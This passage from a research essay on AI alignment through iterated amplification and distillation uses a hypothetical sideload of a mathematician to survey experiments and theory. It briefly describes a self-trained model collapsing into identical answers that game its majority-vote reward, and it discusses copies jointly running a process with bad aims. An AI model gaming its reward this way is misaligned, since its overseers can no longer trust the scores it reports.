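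Christiano is sure that this definition isn't the right one, but it still separates useful divisions from useless ones. If Hana's copy asks another copy whether a certain function is continuous, the question could come up in many projects, and someone who has never heard of the conjecture can answer it. If the first copy instead asks whether this is the right way to think about the conjecture, she has left nothing out, and the second copy faces the same difficulty she does.

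Christiano also accepts that some skills can't be divided without loss. People who speak French and English can translate a sentence without being able to explain how they did it. If no copy may look at the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of division the system might lose its French entirely and have to rely on a dictionary. He would divide such tasks anyway. He hopes that enough copies of a person who can respond only to the billion most common questions could still reach any level of intelligence together. The loss matters more for a sideload than for his own scheme, because the engineers chose Hana for her sense of which lemma looks promising, and she can't explain that either.

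Yudkowsky's critique starts from the copies' one-day limit. Each copy is a clever person who knows only arithmetic and could learn algebra by evening. Yudkowsky asks how any number of such copies would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without calculating the full table of second derivatives. He chose this example because he knows of no everyday analogy that would let someone without calculus understand the method well enough to use it. He grants that the copies might succeed by carrying out, step by step, a program that none of them understands. But then, he argues, the program would be doing the thinking, and the copies' good intentions would have no effect on it. He calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

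Christiano had posed a very similar problem two years earlier. Copies of someone who has never learned calculus must write a good textbook on general relativity, and each copy lasts only one day. Perhaps no copy could learn enough in a day to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies, which he called hard. Zhu's answer to this kind of problem is strong HCH, where knowledge builds up in a shared memory that the copies maintain like ants in a colony, though he admits he is confused about the details.

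With shared memory, copies of a person can carry out any program, so in principle they can produce anything a computer can. But this also supports much of Yudkowsky's argument about control, because the more the result depends on the contents of the memory rather than on any copy's understanding, the less reason there is to start with someone trustworthy. Christiano agrees that well-meaning copies can together carry out a process with bad aims, and that amplification works only if they can avoid this. He describes the disagreement as about how far thinking can be divided.

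Hana's sideload has an easier task than Yudkowsky's copies. Those copies are limited to one day because developers can collect many training examples of what a person does in a day but few of what they do in a month. A sideload built from a year of recordings would begin with most of a mathematician's education. Yudkowsky himself believes that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. Hana's copies would have trouble if the conjecture required an idea that she has never had and that takes longer to learn than one copy can work. In human science, textbooks let students learn in months what took their predecessors decades. The copies would need notes as good as those textbooks, and would have to write them before any copy fully understood the subject.

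### Experiments with people

Christiano wanted to settle the disagreement with experiments on simple tasks. Ought, a research organisation, supported or ran several of them. It studied whether people can do complex thinking in small, isolated pieces, an idea it calls "factored cognition".

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe a test from late 2018 that comes close to Yudkowsky's picture of short-lived copies passing notes. They recruited 103 programmers to solve Project Euler problems in ten-minute turns. Each player continued from earlier players' notes and code, then passed the work to someone new. One of the players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem working alone. Together, the players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

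The longest chain had 41 players. Early on, one line of code wrongly ruled out a digit, and the mistake remained to the end because nobody could both understand the program and find the bug in ten minutes. That chain took nearly seven hours, several times what one person should have needed. On another problem, the players got within a hundred-millionth of the right answer. One of them recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same player got the most done when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

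Goldhaber and Evans do not conclude that the method is much less efficient than working alone. The players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies, and there was no careful comparison with solo work. Their effort also averaged only 72 minutes per problem. The results are as consistent with bad note-taking as with Yudkowsky's worry.

Ought (2020) then tested a tree to check arguments instead of solving problems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and backed the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Judges saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If they found any step unconvincing, the whole claim counted as false. The judges gave 2,722 estimates. A tree of depth 0 contained only the claim, depth 1 added quotations,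 and depth 2 added subclaims.

| Depth | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Accuracy rises with depth, but these figures overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the rule for combining estimates separately for each depth, after seeing the results. With other reasonable rules, accuracy at depth 2 was as low as 55%. Judges gave 33 correct verdicts out of 51 at depth 1 and 34 out of 49 at depth 2, and Ought says it can't tell from its data whether accuracy really differs between the two depths. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely.

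The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which sounded convincing out of context. The full review made clear they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered over several paragraphs, and no short quotation included enough of them to correct the impression. In another tree, every subclaim was reasonable, but together they didn't support the conclusion, and the judges missed the gap. A long proof can fail in the same ways. Each lemma may look sound to the copy who checks it, even though two distant lemmas use the same word with different meanings.

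These experiments give Christiano little support, but they don't refute him, since his scheme needs far larger trees than anyone could fill with paid volunteers. A commenter under *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* found the results not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the follow-up work. Ought had hoped to show that accuracy keeps rising with depth, up to trees of depth 5 and collections of whole books. It later focused on Elicit, a product it built partly to try out its alignment ideas, as it explains in *AMA Ought*. There it also points to similar machine-learning work, such as Selection-Inference, which has a language model reason in steps that each make sense on their own instead of training it only on the final answer.

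### Teams of language models

Replacing the volunteers with copies of a language model removes some of the obstacles that Ought ran into. A model can read ten pages of notes in seconds, so the relay players' worst problem almost disappears. It can also read a whole film review at once, so nobody has to divide it. Developers can run as many copies as they can pay for and give each one a calculator, a search engine and a place to run code.

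The harder problems remain. If a planner divides a task badly, even capable workers will give good answers to the wrong subquestions. Evidence that makes sense only as a whole still loses its meaning when someone splits it up. Copies of one model will probably disagree less than Ought's judges did, but they will also share more mistakes, which makes voting less useful. If the copies resemble Centaur, which often kept using a sorting rule after the rule had stopped working, a long chain of them could pass along a bad assumption, as the 41 programmers did with their bug.

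To find out whether dividing the work helps, the engineers should compare Hana's team with a single copy that gets the same total computing power. If a team of twenty-one beats one copy working for an hour, it may only have had more time. The single copy should be free to think for twenty-one hours, or to make twenty-one attempts and choose among them with the same proof checker. The engineers should also run a team made from the base model without Hana's data, since a strong base model might solve the problem without her. Dividing the work has helped if Hana's team still wins and solves problems that no single copy could solve through longer thought or repeated attempts.

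## What have trained amplify-and-distil loops achieved?

The most successful loop of this kind trained DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone and reached a superhuman level in all three within a day. Researchers have since run similar loops on small algorithmic puzzles, mathematics and computer code. Language models trained this way mostly improved for a few rounds, then improved more slowly, stopped improving or got worse.

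### AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network looks at a board position and makes two quick guesses. It gives each move *a* a probability p(*a*), and it predicts the result of the game with a number v between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training as a repeated cycle:

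1. A search program simulates many continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried.
2. The search gives each move a new probability π(*a*), based on how often it explored that move.
3. AlphaZero picks a move using π, searches again for the other side, and plays on until the game ends with result z.
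4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. The adjusted network guides the next searches.

The search is the amplification, because it calls the same network many times before choosing a move. Step 4 is the distillation. Apart from a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, it lowers the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(*a*) ln p(*a*).

The first part trains the network to predict from a position who will win the game, and a sideload's training has no equivalent. The second part is the penalty used in imitation learning, with the search as the demonstrator instead of a person.

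Starting from random moves, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. After eight hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. These times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, and it beat AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor at DeepMind, by 60 to 40. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network was replacing a great deal of search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) reports a similar loop for the board game Hex, which also started from scratch and beat an established program, MoHex 1.0.

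Not all of this strength ended up in the network. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives ratings for AlphaGo Zero, which used nearly the same loop. The finished program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. A gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Distillation had produced a fast player of roughly professional strength, but the program still needed search to play far beyond human level. By then, further training no longer made the network noticeably better at predicting the search.

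Go has two features that mathematical research lacks. Its rules are exact, so the search can compute the position that follows from any move, and every game ends with a clear winner. Nobody can list the possible next steps in Hana's project or say exactly where each one would lead. A proof checker can verify a result only when someone has written a complete formal proof, so it can't score a promising definition halfway through the year. AlphaGo Zero also had millions of games to learn from, and Hana has only one conjecture.

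AlphaZero's success says little about preserving a person's judgement either, because it never had a person to copy.

### A loop without a winner

Christiano wanted a loop that could work without an outside source to score the answers. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested one on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A hand-written algorithm took the human's place, dividing each question into simpler ones and combining the answers. A neural network, X, had to answer the simpler questions.

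In one task, a table shows where each of 64 items moves in a shuffle, and the question might be where item 5 will be after 40 identical shuffles. The algorithm first queries X for item 5's position after 20 shuffles. If X outputs 12, the algorithm queries X for item 12's position after another 20 and returns the result as its answer. X is then trained to answer the original question in one step.

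At first X answers at random, but the algorithm can handle two or three shuffles by looking them up in the table. Once X has learned those answers, the algorithm can use them for questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Every correct answer X receives to a long question is worked out by the algorithm and earlier versions of X.

X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a network trained directly on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The goal was to match that network, since correct answers are the best possible training data. Errors built up slightly. X was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was a little less accurate on each new level of difficulty than X was on the level below, because the team needed several correct answers from X at once.

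The experiment also included something like a small sideload. To reduce calls to the algorithm, Christiano and colleagues trained a second network to imitate its part in the team, which was to choose subquestions and combine answers. Training this network took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls per task, while learning a task directly took tens of millions of examples. If Hana took the algorithm's place and spent ten minutes on each call, she would need 1,000 to 4,000 hours, which is a lot but far less than she would need to demonstrate every answer. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need much more data.

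The main simplification was that someone already knew a correct way to divide every question. The algorithm also got true answers whenever it looked something up, so each chain of reasoning ended in facts. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can divide real problems, which gave Ought's volunteers most of their trouble. The loop also needs training on all the subquestions that will come up, and nobody knows in advance what those are for an open conjecture.

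In 2019, Owain Evans and colleagues proposed three projects to extend the method. The first would have used high-school mathematics to test whether learning to divide problems works better than training on answers alone. The second would have trained networks on the internal steps of ordinary computer programs, and the third would have used more computation on harder questions. As of June 2019, they were looking for collaborators but not working on the projects themselves.

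### Better than any of the players

Imitation can produce a model that outperforms its demonstrators without search or division of labour. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players below a chosen rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the one trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players.

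The improvement depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a network plays each move as often as it predicts that a player would. This averages the players' results, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, it can't beat the best of them. Near temperature 0, the network almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely. This works like a vote, because when one player blunders, most of the others don't. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but the gain came largely from a minority of positions and exceeded five points in some.

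Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 network failed because its players were too similar. A weak player can resemble a stronger player who makes random mistakes, and voting removes those mistakes. Players rated 1500 choose more similar moves, so voting corrects less. The researchers stress that they found evidence of fewer errors but none of new ideas beyond those of human experts. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes this removal of errors from two other routes, which it calls skill selection and skill generalization, and finds that diverse data helps.

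Hana's engineers have one expert instead of thousands. Zhang and colleagues show that one expert can be enough if her mistakes are random. A low-temperature sideload could therefore avoid Hana's lapses, but not her blind spots.

### Training on the majority vote

Suppose the engineers turn voting into a loop, training each new copy of Hana to match the majority choice of five copies from the previous round. Even if training introduces no errors, the share of counterexamples at Hana's dead end rises from 70% to 84% after the first round, as before, then to 97% after the second and over 99.9% after the third. More rounds change little, because the copies almost always agree. If the stronger lemma was the right move, the engineers have trained the copies to choose it very rarely.

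Experiments on mathematics problems show both the early gains and the danger. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) attempt each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded the attempts that gave it. The model was therefore trained by reward rather than imitation, but the reward depended entirely on its own answers. At its best, the model solved about twice as many problems on new tests as it had at the start. With two of the three training sets, it did as well as a model trained on the real answers.

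With the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on real answers kept improving. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This earned a perfect score because 32 identical answers always agree with the majority. Shafayat and colleagues suggest testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers so that training can be stopped before the collapse. That should work, but it requires the outside check that the method was meant to avoid.

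A model can become more certain by training on its own output, even without voting. In theory, training on exact samples of that output should leave the model unchanged on average. Ordinary settings prevent this by leaving out the least likely words and training twice on a single answer to each prompt. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) measured the effect using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many options. Entropy on the model's own training answers fell by 60% over four rounds. A sideload that trained on its own work could therefore sound increasingly confident without having learned any mathematics.

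Keeping the answers varied helps. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), a model that trained on majority votes improved early and then mostly levelled off. A version that also kept its answers varied improved for longer and settled at a higher accuracy. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), votes among several models worked less well on unfamiliar problems when all the models had trained on the same generated data. This is a problem for a team of sideloads, since the engineers want every copy to be as much like Hana as possible.

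### Training on checked answers

A language-model loop is more like AlphaZero's when it includes a reliable check. Ord thinks such a loop might improve language models a great deal, but he warns that it could level off quickly, need a larger model for each round, or work only in areas such as mathematics and coding.

The methods most similar to AlphaZero's search through possible steps in solving a maths problem, then retrain the model on what they find. One, rStar-Math, verifies each step by running code. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), four rounds of search and retraining brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 90.0% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. In an earlier project, *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024), the third round raised overall accuracy on new problems only slightly and made the model worse at the easier ones, so the researchers stopped after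 three rounds.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested what such rounds add by giving a model with 4 billion parameters puzzles that a computer can check exactly. Each puzzle contains two examples of a text being changed, such as a name being reformatted, and the model must write a short program that makes the same change to other texts. In each round, the model attempts new puzzles, a checker keeps the programs that work, and the next version of the model learns to imitate them.

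Before the first round, the model solved about 47% of the easier test puzzles in at least one of eight attempts. The first round raised this by 6.4 percentage points and the second by 2.3. On harder puzzles in the same run, the gains grew slightly, from 3.2 to 3.9 points, but Strozzi reports that gains shrank overall across four separate training runs. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the original model beat the trained one in all four runs.

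An example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of proving either of two lemmas on each attempt. Training raises its chance on the first lemma to 20% but lowers its chance on the second to 0.1%. It will then prove this many of the two lemmas on average:

| Attempts at each lemma | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 1.45 | 1.06 |

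The trained model is much more useful when only a few attempts are practical, but it has nearly lost an ability that the original had. Strozzi concludes that the rounds made existing skills easier to use and did not create new ones. Four runs of one small model can't establish this for language models in general, and Strozzi describes them as only indicative. Training with reward may also go further than imitating successes. Strozzi cites the ProRL study, in which a model trained with reward for much longer solved problems that the original never solved. However, another study found that original models also overtook their reward-trained versions when both were given many attempts.

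*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for imitation. Each generation of a model was trained on earlier generations' plans that had passed a check. Later generations found much longer plans than the original model could. Strozzi's comparison at many attempts would be a good test of whether the training created a new ability or made a rare one common.

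Problem decomposition can also supply training material. In *LADDER* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters invented easier versions of hard integrals, and easier versions of those, then practised on them with a reward for correct solutions. Integrals suit this method because anyone can check an answer by differentiating it. The model scored 73% on the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student contest where people typically score 15 to 30%. It scored 90% when it could also practise on its own variants of each contest problem before answering.

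This is a large gain, but the easier integrals were exercises rather than parts of the original problem, so the model, unlike HCH, didn't have to combine their answers. Hana's sideload could practise in the same way on simpler conjectures if it could invent some that taught it something about the real one and had proofs the checker could confirm.

### Copying a model that has seen the answer

Another way to make a better teacher is to give a copy of the student model extra information. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher reads the attempt alongside a correct solution or a list of errors. The student then learns to match the teacher's predictions word by word. In this method, called self-distillation, the extra information replaces a longer search or a larger team.

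Early reports said that it worked better than reward training. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, found that the coding results came from testing models on the same problems they had practised. They repeated the experiment with half of the problems set aside for the test. The scores changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Self-distillation, practised problems | Self-distillation, new problems | Reward training, new problems |
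|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The result was similar in science. Self-distillation on chemistry questions raised the 8-billion-parameter model's chemistry accuracy from 41% to 78%, but lowered its accuracy in the other areas by an average of 17 points. Reward training raised chemistry accuracy to 69% and slightly improved accuracy in the other areas.

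Adhinarta and colleagues also examined a version for mathematics in which the teacher could reason at length before answering and the student could not. Showing the teacher a correct solution barely changed its predictions. Most of the gain came from the student picking up the habits of the longer reasoning, so distilling the extra thinking time helped even though distilling the solution did not.

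They also cite earlier findings that a teacher given the answer in advance rarely writes words such as "wait" or "perhaps", and that a student that copies it gets worse at catching its own mistakes. Hana's engineers could cause the same damage by training only on her team's finished proofs, which leave out the failed attempts and the moments when a copy noticed that an approach wasn't working.

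## When is the amplified system too complex to distil?

Hana's team of twenty-one is expensive to run, and the engineers want a single model to give the same answers for a fraction of the computation. For that to work, three things have to be true:

1. Some model within the engineers' limits on size and running time gives nearly the same answers as the team.
2. Training can find that model from a number of examples that the engineers can afford.
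3. The model goes on giving the team's answers when the questions are new.

Each of these can fail while the others hold, and each failure would need a different response. A larger student helps if no small one can do the job, but it does little if training doesn't produce the right student or if the student has learned a rule that works only on the training questions.

### Undoing a scramble

Let f be a function that scrambles 20-bit numbers, turning each one into a different 20-bit number. Suppose f(x) is quick to compute, but the only way to find the x that produced a given y is to try one x after another until f(x) = y. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates, so the search takes about half a million tries on average. This search resembles an amplified team with a perfect proof checker, because it repeats a quick step many times and can always recognise the right answer.

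A student can replace this search with a table that stores a 20-bit answer for each of the 1,048,576 possible values of y. The table takes up about 2.6 megabytes, and each question then needs only one lookup.

With 64-bit numbers, the table would need 8 bytes for each of 2⁶⁴ values, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ bytes, which would fill roughly 150 million one-terabyte drives. The search is still possible, because a million machines that each made a billion tries a second would find an answer in about two and a half hours on average. So a large team can answer the question, but a student of ordinary size that has to answer at once can't. More training data wouldn't help, because the engineers can already make as many correct examples as they like by choosing x and computing f(x).

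The example depends on there being no shortcut for reversing f. If f just added 12,345, the student could reverse it by subtracting 12,345. Cryptographers use many functions that they believe are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but nobody has proved that such functions exist.

The table is an example of amortisation, which means doing computation once during training so that each later question needs little. Amortisation can also be partial. Applying f repeatedly to any number eventually leads back to that number, so the 2⁶⁴ numbers form closed loops. Suppose the engineers walk around every loop once and store a checkpoint every 2²⁰ steps, with a link to the checkpoint before it. To unscramble y, the student walks forward from y to the next checkpoint, follows the link back, and walks forward again until it reaches y. The number just before y is the answer. This takes about a million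 steps per question and 280 terabytes of storage, so the student is far smaller than the full table and far faster than the search. Storing more checkpoints reduces the steps needed, but if f has no structure to exploit, the number of stored entries multiplied by the number of steps has to stay near the number of possible inputs.

A team's total computation is therefore a poor predictor of how well the team will distil. A small table could replace the HCH tree that counted the ways to make 100, because the tree's copies kept answering the same questions. The 64-bit search can't reuse answers like this, because unscrambling one number doesn't help to unscramble the next.

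Mathematical research probably lies between these cases. If Hana's team finds a proof after forty failed approaches, a student might learn which approaches tend to fail on which problems and skip most of them. AlphaGo Zero's network learned enough from search to play like a human professional without searching, but it needed search to play far better than that.

It is easy to overlook how much each student has to compress, because the engineers run only one team of twenty-one in each round, which doesn't seem to take much compute. But the new student has to do in one run what those twenty-one runs did, and they came from a student that had already compressed an earlier team. After four rounds, the student is standing in for the 160,000 imitations on the bottom level of the full tree. If the work doesn't repeat itself or follow patterns, a student of fixed size will eventually fall behind,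 even though each round adds only one level.

### Steps that have to happen in order

A student with enough memory may still be unable to finish in time if the task has too much serial depth, which is the number of computing steps that must happen in sequence because each needs the previous one's result. If Hana's second lemma depends on the exact form of the first, twenty more copies won't let the team prove both at once.

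Serial depth matters for distillation because a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time. The network can therefore do many computations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence, with each using the result of the last.

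*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys theorems that make this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers, writes no intermediate steps, and stores its numbers with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it can't solve any problem outside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using a polynomial number of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. To prove the limit, researchers build a small circuit for each part of each layer and connect the circuits. The combined circuit has fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed, and its majority gates handle the averaging that transformers do when they combine information from different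 positions.

Deciding whether any route connects two points in a network probably lies outside TC⁰, according to *Let Me Think!* (2025). The obvious method follows the links one by one. A faster method finds all pairs of points within two links of each other, then within four, then eight, doubling each time. It needs about ten rounds for a thousand points, but larger networks need more rounds, so a model with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few. Doubling also works for the shuffling questions that Christiano and colleagues' model learned to answer in one step, and six rounds are enough for 63 shuffles.

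Making each layer wider is a poor substitute for adding layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that, with a fixed number of layers, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input's length to solve problems outside TC⁰. Letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of that length is enough to solve some important problems that are probably outside TC⁰.

These theorems have two weaknesses as a guide to practice. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, so the barrier is only a well-supported belief. The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so a model with a hundred layers might still handle every network that Hana's team ever draws.

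Written reasoning gets around the limit. When a model writes an intermediate step and reads it back, the next word gets another pass through all the layers. How much this adds depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length *n* of the input:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
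| About *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one reading, but nothing that needs more than about *n*² time |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

Most of these results appear in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, and their assumptions differ slightly from row to row. The entry on fixed memory comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) includes a related result, that a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates if it writes T steps. All of these theorems show that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will produce it.

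An idealised HCH tree can be even harder to match. For example, the copies can work out who wins a board game that lasts at most *n* moves. To decide whether the player to move can force a win, a copy lists the legal moves and asks another copy about each resulting position. No copy needs to understand strategy, and a tree *n* levels deep always gets the right answer. Deciding who wins such games is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The tree can't go beyond PSPACE if each copy does only a polynomial amount of work, because a single computer could work through the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current branch.

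So the ideal tree can solve every problem in PSPACE, while a student that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve only problems in P. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is larger than P, though this too is unproven. If they are right, some HCH trees have no fast student, whatever the training method. The engineers couldn't run such a tree in full, because the number of copies grows exponentially with depth. They would work toward it one round at a time, and when a student fell short, the next team would rely on its mistakes.

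### Training has to find the student

A small, fast student can exist and still be out of reach. Cryptography supplies the extreme case. A pseudorandom function is cheap to compute for anyone who has its secret key, but to everyone else its outputs look like random numbers. If the team's answers came from such a function, a model with the key stored in its weights would be an excellent student. Yet the examples would give training no usable clue to the key. With a 128-bit key, a computer testing 10¹⁸ keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. (This assumes that the function is as secure as cryptographers believe.)

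No mathematician's answers are like that, but ordinary training also fails on some much simpler functions. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies one called parity. Suppose there are 64 switches, each set to +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of 32 of them. Anyone who knows which 32 switches matter can work out the answer at once. The student sees only the settings and the answers, and the 32 switches could be any of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets.

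Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error. This works when a partly right guess scores better than a wrong one, but in parity a partly right guess scores no better. A student that has found 31 of the 32 switches, with one wrong switch in place of the last, is right half the time, no more often than a coin toss would be. Huang and colleagues cite a theorem about gradient methods whose gradients are slightly imprecise. If the number of examples and steps is only polynomial in the number of switches, any such method does almost no better than always answering zero.

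The examples do contain enough information to identify the right switches. If none of the answers is wrong, a method from linear algebra can find them from a few more than 64 examples. So a function can be easy for one learner and practically impossible for another, and Hana's engineers care whether gradient descent can learn it.

Showing the student intermediate steps makes the problem easy. The teacher multiplies the 32 switches in pairs, then multiplies the 16 results in pairs, and so on for five levels, which gives 31 products. To learn a first-level product, the student has to pick the right pair out of 2,016. The right pair matches the teacher every time, and any other pair matches half the time, so even a crude learner can find it.

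Huang and colleagues then remove the written steps in stages, one for each level. In the first stage, the student sees all the intermediate products. Each later stage blanks out another level, which the student must then compute internally. They prove that a five-layer transformer can learn this 32-switch problem in five stages, using a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of switches. After the last stage, it gives the answer in a single pass. An older method that removed the steps one at a time would have needed 31 stages.

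The proof covers a simplified transformer. Huang and colleagues designed its attention to follow the levels of the calculation, and somebody had to know the right intermediate products in advance. The student also needs a layer for every level, so the limit on serial depth still applies. The result still matters for how the engineers should distil. They originally planned to save only the team's questions and final answers, which would fail for a task like parity however much data they collected. The twenty-one copies also leave a full record of who asked each question and what answer they received, and a student may need that record to learn anything.

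### The alien actress

Another difficulty arises when engineers score a student on probabilities. The student then has to work out the odds of everything Hana might do, which can be much harder than doing any one of those things. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an alien actress who must be smarter than the person she plays.

The scramble shows how large the difference can be. Suppose Hana picks a random 64-bit number and writes its scrambled form on one line of a file and the number itself on the next. This takes one run of f. To predict the second line from the first, a model must unscramble the number, which took a million machines more than two hours. Ordinary papers have a milder version of the problem. Hana might find an argument first and then work out what it proves, but her paper states the theorem at the top, so the model has to guess the proof from the theorem.

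In general, as *Alignment as uploading with more steps* points out, a predictor would have to estimate the odds from many runs of a program that behaves like Hana. Estimating a 1% chance to within about a tenth of a percentage point takes roughly 10,000 runs. The predictor also has to account for everything Hana has written so far. One simple way is to run the program from the beginning many times and discard every run that doesn't match her pages. If those pages involved forty choices between two equally likely options, about one run in a trillion would match.

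One run is enough if the agent always does the same thing in the same state, which is why Wyeth wants the learner to see Hana's brain data. But the data must include whatever determines the outcome. In the file example, the recording would have to show her picking the number.

Hana's engineers have more information when they distil the team than when they first imitate Hana, because the team is software and they can record every random choice it makes. If they own the model, they can also save the probability it gave to every possible next word, which teaches the student more than the chosen word alone. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) note in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that people who distil from proprietary models often can't get these probabilities. Even with these probabilities, the engineers can't read off how likely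 the team was to reach a particular final answer, since its twenty-one copies could have reached it in a vast number of ways.

Having every copy choose its most likely word would remove the randomness. But copies asked the same question would then all give the same answer, so voting and repeated attempts would stop working.

The argument is weaker against students that don't need to predict perfectly. The engineers want one good proof, and a student could provide one even if it were quite wrong about how often the team would have chosen a different one. The alien actress example shows that the last improvements in prediction can be far harder than acting. A student under strong pressure to make those improvements may develop abilities that neither Hana nor the team has.

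### The right answers for the wrong reason

A student can match the team on every training example and still have learned a different rule. Suppose the team decides whether a number *n* is prime by looking for divisors, and the engineers train a student on every odd number from 3 to 339. The student learns a quicker test, which accepts *n* as prime if 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. This test is right for every training number but wrong for the next odd number, 341, which passes even though it equals 11 × 31.

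Such exceptions are rare. The student's rule wrongly accepts only 245 of the odd numbers below a million. If the engineers checked it on a thousand of those odd numbers, chosen at random, they would have about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes. But mathematicians don't choose their questions at random. If Hana's team is looking for numbers that behave like primes without being prime, it will keep asking about the cases that the student gets wrong.

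The loop makes this more likely because each student goes on to assist a team working on harder questions than any the student was trained on. The self-distilled models that Adhinarta and colleagues tested had the same gap, improving only on the coding problems they had practised.

The engineers can find such errors by running the full team on a sample of the new questions and comparing its answers with the student's. This takes twenty-one times as much compute per question as running the student. The sample should include questions that the next team asks, not only questions like those in the training data.

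### How well do students learn from stronger teachers?

The most systematic measurements come from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters to predict web text, using up to 512 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then fitted a formula for the student's loss, which is its average penalty for bad predictions. In simplified form it is

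L(student) = L(teacher) + *g* × (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵞ.

N is the size of the student, D is the amount of text it learns from, and the other letters in the bracket are constants fitted to the data. The factor *g* depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have learned on its own. If N and D were unlimited, the bracket would shrink to zero and the student would match the teacher. The formula predicts the measured losses to within about 1%.

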